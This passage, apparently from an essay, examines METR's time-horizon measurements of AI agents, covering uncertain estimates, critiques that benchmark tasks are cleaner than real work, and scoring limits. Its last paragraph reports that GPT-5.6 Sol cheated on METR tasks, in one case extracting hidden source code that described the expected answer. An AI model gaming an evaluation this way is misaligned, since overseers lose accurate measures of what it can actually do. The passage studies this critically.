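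The latest values are very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set contains few very long tasks, and that the human times for these are more often guessed than measured. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

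Even so, the rise from seconds to hours is strong evidence that incoherence does not stop agents at any fixed length. An agent that finishes a 12-hour task must have kept to its goal well enough to complete it and escaped any loop it entered. The horizon doesn't measure how coherent the run was, because only the result is scored. An agent that wrote ten times too much and repeated 50 calls would get the same credit as one that worked directly. Human hours are also a poor guide to how many steps the agent took, since it may do in a few calls what takes a person all day.

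The tasks leave out much of what causes drift. Timothy B. Lee points out that they are well defined and self-contained, whereas in real workplaces goals can change during a project and people may disagree about whether the work is finished. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that agents can do. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict. A difference in task length could arise because messier work exposes more incoherence or because it requires knowledge that the agents lack, and the difference alone does not show which.

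METR also records failures without their causes, and a model's tendencies can change the result considerably. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Counting them as failures would treat a tendency to cheat as an inability to do the work, while counting them as successes would credit the model with work it had not done.
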